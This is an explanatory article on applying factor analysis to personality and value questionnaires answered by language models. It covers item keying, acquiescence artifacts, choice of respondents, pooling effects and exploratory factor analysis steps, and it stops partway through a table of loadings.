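# Factor analysis of personality and value questionnaires given to language models

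## Questionnaires, factors and the human structures expected

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements that people rate by how well each one describes them. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires to measure lasting differences between people, and wrote similar ones for values, the goals that a person treats as important in life. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have interpreted the scores as traits of the models. This interpretation assumes that a model's answers group together in the way people's answers do. Researchers can test this assumption with factor analysis, a family of statistical methods for working out how many dimensions underlie a set of answers and which statements go with each dimension.

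A language model that agrees with opposing statements can get the same trait score as a person who is middling on that trait. *The 10-Item Big Five Inventory* describes the BFI-10, a questionnaire for studies with very little time, which has only two statements for each of five traits. The two for extraversion are "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved", according to *BFI-10 English Items*, a sheet from the German social-science institute GESIS. Suppose a model answers "agree" to both, which counts as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The scoring procedure reverses the answer to "is reserved", so that 4 becomes 2, and averages the two numbers to give an extraversion score of 3. A person who is moderately outgoing and moderately reserved also gets a 3, so the scores alone don't distinguish the person from the model.

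In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often agreed with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

### Items, keys and scale scores

Each statement, with its rating scale, is an item. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of them, and its best-known questionnaire has 50 items, ten for each of five traits. "Am the life of the party" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion, because agreement indicates more of the trait. "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, because agreement indicates less. ("Is reserved" is reverse-keyed too; PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology studies online, marks it so.)

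The researcher first recodes the reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more of the trait. On a five-point scale, an answer $x$ becomes $6 - x$. The scale score is then the sum or mean of the answers to all the items for one trait; IPIP recommends the sum. The University of Texas' *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* page gives an example on a seven-point scale, where a participant answers 5 to "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and 2 to "Reserved, quiet". The 2 becomes a 6, and the mean is 5.5. Recoding assumes that a respondent who agrees with an item will disagree with its opposite, as this participant does.

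When the answers do not point the same way, the key itself starts to produce the scores. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 300 IPIP items to 56 models, and five of the models returned the same number to every single item. Take a hypothetical model of that kind that answers "Very Accurate" to everything, and score it with the key of the 50-item questionnaire:

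| Scale | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Scale score (possible range 10 to 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | 34 |
| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Intellect or imagination | 7 | 3 | 38 |

The scores in the last column come entirely from the number of reverse-keyed items in each scale, though they look like the personality of someone imaginative, fairly kind and orderly, and easily upset. Psychologists call a tendency to answer toward one end of the response scale, whatever the item, a response bias. IPIP's reason for alternating reverse-keyed and regular items is that it makes people attend to the content.

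### Putting a questionnaire to a model

Researchers give a questionnaire to a language model by putting it in a prompt, the text that the model continues. They usually keep the original instruction and items and ask for only a number. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) uses the 44-item Big Five Inventory in this way, with the instruction "Please return the number corresponding to the answer options". In most of their runs, Sühr and colleagues begin the prompt with a few sentences describing a person for the model to imitate (a persona prompt). The rest of the prompt consists of the instruction, one item, five numbered options from "Disagree" to "Agree", and the word "Answer:". They limited the GPT models to a single token of output (a word or a piece of one).

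Researchers use different methods to get numerical answers from models. For Llama 2, Sühr and colleagues took the probabilities that the model assigned to the permitted answers and rescaled them to sum to one. Meyer and colleagues constrained the output of open-weight models and searched the text of proprietary ones for the answer. When the output contained no answer, Sühr and colleagues coded it as 3, the midpoint, whereas *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, treats it as missing. Treating it as missing seems safer for factor analysis. A refusal coded as 3 enters the correlations as if it were a considered neutral answer, and if a model refuses several items together, those items will appear related.

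Temperature controls how often a model produces tokens other than its most probable one. At 0 the output is in principle the same every time, and higher values make it vary. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested six models and found that the scores sensitive to temperature were neuroticism and extraversion. Studies differ widely in the temperatures they use. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) ran everything once at 0 and once at 0.7, while *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) drew a temperature between 0 and 1 at random for each of 401 runs per model.

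The studies also differ in context, the text the model has before it when it answers. Rozen and colleagues put all 57 items of a value questionnaire into one prompt. Meyer and colleagues gave each of 300 items a fresh context. Sühr and colleagues tried both separate and shared contexts, and in the shared version each prompt included the earlier items and the model's answers to them.

Whether items share a context affects the correlations that factor analysis relies on. In a shared context, two items may correlate simply because the answer to one influenced the answer to the other. Fresh contexts rule that out, but if the prompt and settings are identical in every run, the answers to two items are independent random draws, and their correlation across runs is zero apart from chance. Any real correlation then has to come from something that changes between runs and affects many items at once,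 such as the persona, the temperature or the model itself.

According to IPIP, the order of the items and the number of answer options have little effect on people's results, but this can't be assumed for models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares two differently worded sets of instructions with the same meaning and answer options. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed their answers relatively little. Other models changed theirs more, some of them more in one language than in another. On the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, the wording had an especially large effect on whether the models gave a scorable answer.

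### The factor equation

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from correlations among items and take to explain them. The usual measurement model, meaning the equation that states how answers depend on traits and error, is

$$x = \Lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the list of one respondent's answers, one per item. With language models, the respondent could be a run, a persona or a whole model. The respondent's positions on the factors, which are not observed, are written $\eta$ (eta). The table $\Lambda$ (capital lambda) has a row for each item and a column for each factor, and its entries, called loadings, measure how strongly each item is related to each factor. The term $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answers, such as quirks of wording, momentary noise or a misread item.

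Take the two extraversion items again, before recoding, and suppose for the moment that one factor lies behind them:

$$x_1 = 0.8\,\eta + \varepsilon_1 \qquad \text{("is outgoing, sociable")}$$
$$x_2 = -0.7\,\eta + \varepsilon_2 \qquad \text{("is reserved")}$$

The loadings are invented for illustration, and all the variables except the errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A respondent one standard deviation above average on the factor will tend to answer 0.8 standard deviations above average on the first item and 0.7 below average on the second. The factor accounts for $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the variation in answers to the first item. If the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between the two items is the product of their loadings:

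$$r_{12} = 0.8 \times (-0.7) = -0.56$$

Researchers have to work in the other direction, from the correlation of $-0.56$ to the loadings. Two items are not enough, since loadings of 0.7 and $-0.8$ would give the same product. Adding "is talkative" as item 3 gives three correlations for three unknown loadings, and $\lambda_1^2 = r_{12}r_{13}/r_{23}$. With four items there are six correlations for four loadings, so the hypothesis of a single factor becomes properly testable, because the correlations can contradict it. Real questionnaires have ten or twelve items per trait, so their correlations can contradict it in many more ways.

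Factor analysis cannot be done on a single completed questionnaire, which contains only one answer per item, because a correlation needs answers that vary from respondent to respondent. If every respondent answers 4 to "is outgoing, sociable", that item cannot be correlated with any other. A factor therefore describes how respondents differ, and a model's mean scores give no information about factors, however carefully they are measured.

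Finding a factor does not establish what it represents. If some models in a group agree with nearly everything and others disagree with nearly everything, "outgoing" and "reserved" will correlate positively although they are opposites, and a single factor that reflects only the tendency to agree will fit both. Peereboom and colleagues make the general point that a common factor makes a measurement model more plausible but does not guarantee that the factor is the trait named in the questionnaire's manual.

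### The structures found in people

Psychologists arrived at the Big Five by collecting the adjectives that people use to describe one another, having many people rate themselves or others on them, and factor-analysing the ratings. Five broad dimensions appeared repeatedly: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (which some questionnaires reverse and call emotional stability). The 50 IPIP items measure the markers of these factors that Lewis Goldberg published in 1992. The BFI-2, which Christopher Soto and Oliver John published in 2017, has 60 items and splits each trait into three narrower facets of four items. Extraversion, for instance, divides into sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

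Soto and John designed the BFI-2 partly to produce simple structure, in which each item loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. When the items are sorted by trait, the human loadings form five blocks, and the reverse-keyed items in each block have the opposite sign from the rest. A model whose answers had the human structure should show the same pattern.

HEXACO is a six-dimensional alternative to the Big Five that Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed from similar studies of adjectives in several languages. Its dimensions are honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The Big Five has no separate dimension for honesty-humility. The short form, the HEXACO-60, has ten items per dimension. In factor analyses of people's answers, its items grouped as they do in the longer version.

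Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges values around a circle according to the motives behind them. The original 1992 version had ten values, and the 2012 revision divided them more finely into 19. Neighbouring values are compatible, while those on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Someone who prizes independence (self-direction) will probably also prize novelty (stimulation) and care less about conformity. The theory therefore predicts that the correlation between two values falls as the distance between them around the circle grows. Since neighbouring values are expected to overlap, a factor analysis of them should not produce simple structure.

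The questionnaire that Rozen and colleagues used, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person to whom something is important, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The researcher then subtracts the respondent's average over all the items, so that a score shows how much one value matters relative to the rest. Rozen and colleagues compared the models with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. In the human data, people in most societies rank care for those close to them high and dominance over others low, and compatible values correlate. These two patterns are separate, so a model could reproduce the ranking perfectly without reproducing the correlations.

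All three structures are less clear in human data than in textbooks. Peereboom and colleagues gave the HEXACO-60 to 365 people in the UK, and the six-dimensional grouping fitted only moderately, scoring 0.75 on a fit index whose usual threshold is 0.95. When they chose the number of factors from the data, they got seven, although most items still grouped sensibly. They add that structures regularly differ between human samples, partly for cultural reasons. For the Big Five, Sühr and colleagues fitted the five-factor grouping to human answers to the IPIP items and got 0.71 on the same index. Soto and John got an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit with the BFI-2 only after allowing for the three facets within each trait and for people's differing tendency to agree.

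A poor fit between a language model's answers and the expected human factor structure is weak evidence by itself. The useful comparison is with the fit of people's answers to the same items, analyzed the same way.

### Structural validity

Structural validity, in current usage, is the degree to which correlations among answers match the dimensions a questionnaire is meant to measure. The term comes from the test theory of the 1950s. A trait such as extraversion has no independent measure to check a test against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), proposed using a theory to predict how the trait relates to other traits and to observable behaviour. The more these predictions hold up, the better supported the interpretation of the test. Jane Loevinger, in *Objective Tests as Instruments of Psychological Theory* (1957), separated out the requirement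 for the test's internal structure, which is that relations among the items should mirror those the theory ascribes to the trait.

Reliability is how consistently a questionnaire measures whatever it measures. The most common measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, rises when the items of one scale correlate with each other, and it can be high even when the scales do not measure distinct traits. In one of Sühr and colleagues' set-ups, Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for people, although its answers did not separate into the five traits.

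Whether the scores predict behaviour is a separate question. Scores with an unclear factor structure might still predict what a model does in conversation, and a model that learned the published questionnaires in training might reproduce their structure without behaving accordingly. The evidence on prediction is mixed. *Large language model psychometrics*, a systematic review (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), cites work in which personality scores predicted performance on later tasks after researchers had steered the model with prompts. It also cites several studies in which the values a model reported on a questionnaire differed from those it expressed in open-ended answers.

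Most of the early work did not examine factor structure. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers gave models personality inventories, computed the scale scores and compared them with human averages. Xingxuan Li and colleagues published *Is GPT-3 a Psychopath?* in 2022, and Keyu Pan and Yawen Zeng gave models the Myers-Briggs test, a popular instrument with poor scientific standing, in 2023. According to Ye and colleagues, early models tended to score above people on dark traits such as psychopathy, while later ones score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. These findings may accurately describe the models' scores, but they don't show that a low neuroticism score means the same thing for a model as for a person, since a model will give some answer to almost any item and a mean can always be computed. Ye and colleagues judge that studies which only administer scales and report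 scores have limited scientific value.

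## Choosing the respondents

A factor analysis starts from a table of answers with one row per respondent and one column per item. In a study of people, each row is a person, but in a study of language models the researcher has to decide whether a row is one run of a model, a model under one persona prompt, a run whose first answer the researcher has fixed, or a whole model. Factor analysis can be run on any of these tables, but the rows differ for a different reason in each, so the factors do not mean the same thing.

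### What makes the rows differ

When a researcher sends one model the same prompt many times, the rows differ only because the model samples its tokens at random, so there may be almost no variation to analyse. Sühr and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and at each temperature most items got the same answer in every run. Peereboom and colleagues got usable variation from two of their three models by mixing temperatures. They also collected 401 further responses at each of ten fixed temperatures to check that the mixing had not produced their results. Factors from repeated runs show only which items tend to change together when a model departs from its usual answers.

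Persona prompts are the common way to get more variation. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built 1,250 prompts by combining 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale. They argue that reproducible personas, unlike random resampling, let a researcher link a row's score on one test to its score on another. They also presented each item separately and ranked the probabilities of the answer options, so the differences between rows came from the text around the items. Factors from such rows show which items' answers vary together when the model imitates different people.

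Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strongly a persona determines a model's answers. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini under each one. The persona's attributes predicted 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but only 19% in the real respondents' answers. Repeated runs of the same persona varied little, by about 12% of the variation that the attributes leave unexplained in people. These personas included the respondent's values, which are close in meaning to many attitude questions. Self-descriptions about hobbies and pets contain less information about personality, so they could predict a smaller share of the variance.

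Sühr and colleagues also tried using no persona, fixing the first answer at one of the five options and having the model answer the other 59 items in the same context. The rows then differ because of that first answer, and the factors can show how consistent a model's later answers are with its earlier ones. This method has only five starting points, however many rows the researcher collects.

When each respondent is a whole model, the rows differ because developers trained the models differently. This design is the closest parallel to a study of people, and its factors describe how existing models differ. The main factor may be something uninteresting, such as model size. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 models from 23 families on cognitive tasks, and the largest component of their scores correlates 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

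A less common design uses variants of one model as respondents. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) has 73 to 89 respondents per base model, created through prompting, in-context examples and further training. Its factors describe which traits change together when someone deliberately modifies a model.

### An individual or a population

Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is a single individual whose answers vary a little, or whether its probability distribution is a population from which each run draws one member. They found both views in earlier work and used both themselves, treating each model as an individual when they measured its tendency to agree and as a population for the factor analysis. Peereboom and colleagues also assumed a population. The assumption has some appeal because a model learns from text by many people, but there was also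 a practical reason for it, since nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

There is decent evidence that models differ as individuals do. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, profiles from repeated runs of one model are much more alike than those of different models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales such as arousal and concreteness, five times each. They split the variance into the ratings all models share, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's departures on particular words, and noise. The departures on particular words averaged 16.9% of the variance, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's own departures on the other scales also predicted its departures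 on a given scale better than other models' departures did. These findings don't validate the personality questionnaires, though, and Kriegmair and Wulff used words because they consider the standard inventories unsuitable for the purpose.

Suchecki and Florès argue instead that a model under a persona prompt behaves more like a judge, who works out from a few cues what a person of that kind would answer, than like a member of a population. Their two models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. If they are right, 14,000 persona rows are all judgements by one judge, and the factors describe which answers that judge expects to go together. This account seems to fit persona data better than either of the older views.

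### Structure between people and within one person

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden pointed out that the evidence for the Big Five comes from comparisons between people, so it doesn't show that one person's answers would vary along the same five dimensions if they filled in the questionnaire every day for a year. In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), Peter Molenaar explained that the factor structure found across people is sure to match the structure within each person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process stays stable over time. He thought psychological processes rarely meet these conditions.

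Typing is a standard example. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster. Both correlations between speed and mistakes are correct, the negative one across people and the positive one within each person.

Variation within a person can be large. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scores people's posts on 26 psychological dimensions and attributes only 26 to 28% of the variance to stable differences between writers. The rest is variation between posts by the same writer. Some of it must be measurement error, but the paper argues that error can't explain all of it, because the differences follow each post's context in ways that earlier research would predict.

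Repeated runs of one model therefore need not show the Big Five, even if the model had a personality in the full human sense. Peereboom and colleagues seem to overlook this at one point. They concede that a model may be an individual, but say that its scores on dark traits should still correlate negatively with its honesty-humility scores, as they do across people. The correlations were about +0.4 across GPT-3.5's runs and −0.33 to −0.57 across people. This is good evidence against treating GPT-3.5's runs as a sample of humanlike respondents, but weak evidence about GPT-3.5 as an individual, because a correlation across people need not hold across one person's repeated answers.

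### How pooling creates correlations

A table that mixes rows from several models can contain a factor that is absent from each model's own rows. Suppose two models each answer the same two items many times. Within each model, the items are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.5. One model averages 2 on both items, and the other averages 4.

To get the correlation in the pooled table, write every answer as its model's mean plus a deviation from that mean. The deviations average zero within each model, so the cross terms vanish when one multiplies out, and two parts remain:

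$$\text{total covariance} = \text{average covariance within models} + \text{covariance of the model means}$$

The variance of each item splits in the same way. With equally many rows from each model, the overall mean is 3 and each model's mean lies 1 away from it on both items. The variance of the means is therefore 1, and so is their covariance:

$$\text{Var} = 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 \qquad \text{Cov} = 0 + 1 = 1 \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.5 \times 1.5}} \approx 0.67$$

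The difference between the models can even hide an opposite correlation within them. Suppose the items "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved" correlate −0.6 within each model before recoding. The covariance within models is then −0.3, the total covariance is 0.7, and the pooled correlation is +0.47.

The factor behind these pooled correlations correctly describes how the two models differ, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to either model. Subtracting each model's mean from its own rows removes the differences between models, and in the first example brings the correlation from 0.67 back to 0. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* does the same for its variants, subtracting from each row the mean for the method used to change the model. A researcher who wants to study the differences between models can instead average each model's runs and analyse only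 the averages.

The same reasoning applies to persona prompts. If personas account for a share $p$ of the variance of both items, then

$$r = p \, r_{\text{between}} + (1-p) \, r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the persona means and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation across repeated runs of one persona. With a fresh context for every item, $r_{\text{within}}$ is about zero. Suppose the persona means correlate at 0.6. At GPT-5-mini's persona share of 0.73, the pooled correlation is 0.44. But models differ in this share. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) estimates it for seven linguistic features of persona-prompted text, and the average runs from 0.505 for Qwen3-4B down to 0.166 for MiniMax-M2-Her. At 0.166 the same persona means would give a pooled correlation of only 0.10. A factor can therefore look weak in one model and strong in another merely because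 the first model's sampling is noisier.

People with the same persona attributes still differ in the ways that a personality questionnaire is meant to measure. When a model answers with a fixed set of persona attributes, the remaining variation is mostly from run to run, and Suchecki and Florès found that run-to-run variation was small. This may be why the models' answers to their 15 questions spanned about five effective dimensions, while people's answers spanned nearly ten.

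The researcher who writes the personas also influences which factors appear. *LMLPA* (2024) combines persona descriptions with 25 personality profiles based on the Big Five to make 250 prompts for GPT-4-Turbo. A prompt that describes someone as extraverted will tend to shift the answers to all the extraversion items together, so a five-factor result from such data would partly reflect the design of the prompts. Prompts that name a value have the same effect on value questionnaires. Collecting several runs per persona at least lets the researcher estimate the covariance between personas separately from the covariance across runs of the same persona.

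### Items that never vary

An item with the same answer in every row can't be correlated with any other, so the researcher has to leave it out. Sühr and colleagues dropped an agreeableness item from one persona condition for this reason, and Peereboom and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4 Turbo entirely. Dropping items is defensible if the researcher lists them, but it removes the items that the model answers most consistently. The researcher also has to drop the same items from the human data before comparing the two.

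Items that hardly ever vary are more dangerous, because the software accepts them even though a single run can determine their correlation. Suppose that in 100 runs a model answers each of two items with a 4 in 99 runs and a 5 in one. The items correlate perfectly if both 5s occur in the same run, but the correlation is −0.01 if they occur in different runs.

One remedy is to record the average of the answer options, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of the single chosen answer. A model that gives 90% to option 4 and 10% to option 5 gets 4.1. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour specific to language models, such as refusing too often, and gave each item to every model 30 times. For the seven models that expose their probabilities, the weighted averages correlated 0.999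 with the averages over runs. Weighted averages help when the rows are personas or models, but not when they are repeated runs of an identical prompt, because the probabilities stay the same.

Researchers can also look for the problem before they start. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports how much of the possible range the scores cover for each model and condition, and what percentage lie at the floor or ceiling. A model that gives the same number for every item is a separate problem, because its row still enters the correlations. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated their main analysis without such models.

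### Too few independent rows

Standard factor analysis assumes that each row is a separate respondent. The 1,250 rows in Serapio-García and colleagues' data contain 50 self-descriptions, each repeated 25 times with slightly different wording around it. The 50 are not all distinct either, since two describe an East Asian man called Tom who loves Italian food, and two describe a widow who wants to travel the world taking photographs.

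*LMLPA* cites a rule of thumb of five respondents per item for exploratory factor analysis. The rule gives a rough idea of the sample size needed, though items with strong loadings need fewer respondents. The table gives the number of distinct respondents, not rows, per item.

| Study | Rows | Distinct respondents | Items | Respondents per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues, with personas | 100 | 100 personas | 60 | 1.7 |
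| Peereboom and colleagues, GPT-4 | 387 | 387 if the model is a population, 1 if it is an individual | 60 | 6.5 or 0.02 |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | 1,250 | 50 self-descriptions | 300 | 0.2 |
| Contreras, first half of the runs | 375 | 25 models | 240 | 0.1 |

Extra runs are easy to add but don't raise the values in the last column. Adding personas that really differ from each other does raise them, and so does shortening the questionnaire. A researcher can also analyse scores for groups of items instead of single items, but the analysis then no longer tests whether the items within a group belong together.

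Contreras weighted each row by 1/15 to account for the repeated runs, so that each model counted once. He then repeated the analysis on the 25 models' averages and got almost the same loadings, with a Tucker congruence of at least 0.99 for every factor (1 means the same pattern). The factors also agreed between the first 15 runs and the last 15, at 0.957 or higher. Because both halves contain the same 25 models, this agreement shows that the models answer consistently, but not whether 25 other models would produce the same factors. Putting different models or different personas in each half is a harder test.

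Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they are not fully independent either. Contreras left out each of the 17 developers in turn, and 90 to 100% of the items stayed on their original factor. The exception was a factor for verbosity, whose congruence fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models. *CogBattery* instead averaged the models within each family and found two dimensions, the same number as in the individual models.

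### Item order, wording and conversation history

The order and wording of the items can change a respondent's answers even when everything else stays fixed. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026) gave models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 27 items on dark traits in 250 random orders, and also tested 100 paraphrases of each item, all at temperature 0 to minimise sampling noise. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewriting the items to suit language models did not significantly change the variability. In a separate comparison at a higher temperature, step-by-step reasoning before the answer generally increased it.

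Paraphrasing increased the variability of the four models with at least 50 billion parameters and had no clear effect on the 19 smaller ones. Conversation history (a shared context) made the small models much less consistent and the large ones more consistent. Reordering the items has an effect only when there is a history, because a model that receives each item alone has no information about their order.

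The result for large models is less certain than its p-value suggests. Tosato and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the effect of history, but a signed-rank test on four models can't give a p-value below 0.06. The test must have treated a smaller unit than the model, probably the individual item, as the independent case.

Tosato and colleagues did no factor analysis, and unstable answers do not rule out a stable structure. If changing the order shifts item scores separately, it adds noise and weakens every correlation. If it pushes many scores up or down together, it creates a factor, for the same mathematical reason that pooling two models does. Giving every item a fresh context avoids the problem. A researcher who needs a shared context can randomise the order for each row and then check whether the scores depend on it. As another check, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives its models the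 whole questionnaire in one call and again in several smaller calls, and measures how far the scores on 12 subscales shift.

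## Exploring which items group together

Exploratory factor analysis estimates factors from a table of answers without fixing in advance which items belong together. The researcher checks that the items correlate enough to be worth analysing, extracts factors, decides how many to keep, rotates them, and names them after the items that load on them. Until the naming step, the analysis uses only the correlations between items, not their meaning.

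An invented questionnaire of four items is small enough to work through by hand. Two items concern extraversion (preferring sociable jobs, rarely speaking up in meetings) and two concern conscientiousness (planning ahead, being disorganised at work). The second item for each trait is reverse-keyed, and the researcher has already recoded it. Suppose that the two extraversion items correlate 0.6, the two conscientiousness items correlate 0.6, and every other correlation is 0:

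$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Checking the correlations

Bartlett's test of sphericity is a test of the hypothesis that all the items are uncorrelated. For $n$ respondents and $p$ items, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = -\left(n - 1 - \frac{2p+5}{6}\right)\ln|R|$$

where $|R|$ is the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 when no items correlate and gets closer to 0 as they overlap more. In the example it is $0.64^2 \approx 0.41$, so 100 respondents give a statistic of about 86. The threshold for significance is 12.6, so the data pass easily.

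The test is easy to pass, and its result depends heavily on $n$. If the researcher copied every row three times to get 400 rows, the correlations would stay the same, but the statistic would rise to about 354. Near-identical rows are easy to collect from language models, so a significant result means very little.

The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin index, or KMO, is less sensitive to the number of rows. It compares the ordinary correlations $r$ with the partial correlations $q$, which are the correlations left between two items once the researcher has removed what they share with all the others:

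$$\text{KMO} = \frac{\sum r^2}{\sum r^2 + \sum q^2}$$

If a factor lies behind several items, any two of them should share little once the others are controlled for, so $q$ is small and KMO is close to 1. Researchers usually want a value above 0.6. The four-item example gets only 0.5 because each group has just two items, with no third item to account for what they share. Adding a third item to each group, correlating 0.6 with the other two, would raise KMO to 0.72. A researcher would write more items at this point, but four are enough to show the remaining steps.

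### Extracting factors

The diagonal of $R$ contains 1s, the whole variance of each item. Factor analysis replaces them with communalities, the part of each item's variance that the factors explain, and models the correlations from that part alone. Nobody knows the communalities beforehand, so principal axis factoring, a common method, starts with a guess and improves it. The first guess is the share of an item's variance that the other items predict, here $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Two factors extracted with that guess explain 0.48 of each item's variance. The software puts 0.48 on the diagonal and extracts again, which gives 0.54, then 0.57, and eventually 0.6. The loadings are then $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$, and the product of the two loadings in each pair is 0.6, the correlation between the two items.

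Principal components analysis keeps the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix. Its components are weighted sums of the answers, chosen to preserve as much of the total variance as possible, including variance that is specific to one item or due to error. In the example, each item has a component loading of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$, so the product of two loadings is 0.8, well above the actual correlation. Components are fine for summarising a table in fewer numbers, but a researcher needs factors to claim that an unobserved trait explains why items correlate. The two methods give more similar results when there are many items with strong loadings. Published studies do not always distinguish between the two terms.

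### Choosing the number of factors

According to *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, choosing the number of factors is the most important decision in the analysis. Most methods for making that choice use eigenvalues. A component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, in units of one item's variance. Each pair in the example contributes one eigenvalue of $1 + 0.6$ and one of $1 - 0.6$, so the four eigenvalues are 1.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 4, the number of items.

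The oldest rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor should explain at least as much as a single item. This rule gives two factors here. But chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1, even when the items are unrelated. Parallel analysis corrects for this. The researcher generates, say, 100 tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and calculates the eigenvalues of each. A factor is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or more strictly the 95th percentile, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. With 100 respondents, both factors pass, each with an eigenvalue of 1.6.

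The two rules often disagree on real data. *Testing a German Adaption of the Entrapment Scale* examined a 16-item questionnaire about feeling trapped, and the first two eigenvalues in one sample were 10.51 and 1.21. The older rule would keep two factors, but only the first eigenvalue was larger than expected by chance.

Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, measured how often such rules find the right number of factors. They simulated answers to 20 items with three main factors and many small nuisance influences. The rule of eigenvalues above 1 found three factors in at most 12% of samples and usually found too many. Parallel analysis with the 95th percentile found three in 92 to 98% of samples when the factors explained most of each item's variance, but in only 3 to 11% when they explained 20 to 40% of it. So parallel analysis is the better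 default, but it is unreliable when the factors explain little of the items' variance.

Studies also differ in which eigenvalues they report. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Chinese Version of the Digital Self-Efficacy Scale*, parallel analysis supported a fourth factor with an eigenvalue of only 0.36 because it exceeded the random-data threshold of 0.23. A threshold that low suggests that the eigenvalues came from a matrix with communalities on its diagonal, for which the usual cutoff of 1 does not apply.

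Parallel analysis can keep too many factors when a language model's answers include several rows per persona. Random eigenvalues get closer to 1 as the number of rows grows. If a table has 1,250 rows from only 50 personas, the random tables have 1,250 independent rows, so the thresholds are too low. It would be fairer to generate random tables with one row per persona and repeat each row as often as in the real data.

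### Rotating and reading the loadings

Many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well. In the example, the software could return loadings of 0.55 on both factors for the two extraversion items, and 0.55 and −0.55 for the two conscientiousness items. These loadings still give correlations of 0.6 within a pair and 0 between pairs, but every item loads on both factors, and neither factor is easy to name. Rotation turns the factors until the loadings are as close as possible to simple structure, here 0.77 on one factor and 0 on the other. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while an oblique one lets them correlate, which is more realistic for personality traits.

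Now suppose that the same four items pair up by keying. The two forward-keyed items (sociable jobs, planning ahead) correlate 0.6, the two reverse-keyed items correlate 0.6 after recoding, and all the other correlations are 0. The matrix has the same entries as before with the items in a different order. Bartlett's statistic, KMO, the eigenvalues and the number of factors are therefore identical, and so is the size of the loadings:

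| Item (after recoding) | Trait | Keying | Paired by trait: factor 1 | Paired by trait: factor 2 | Paired by keying: factor 1 | Paired by keying: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers sociable jobs | Extraversion | Forward | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
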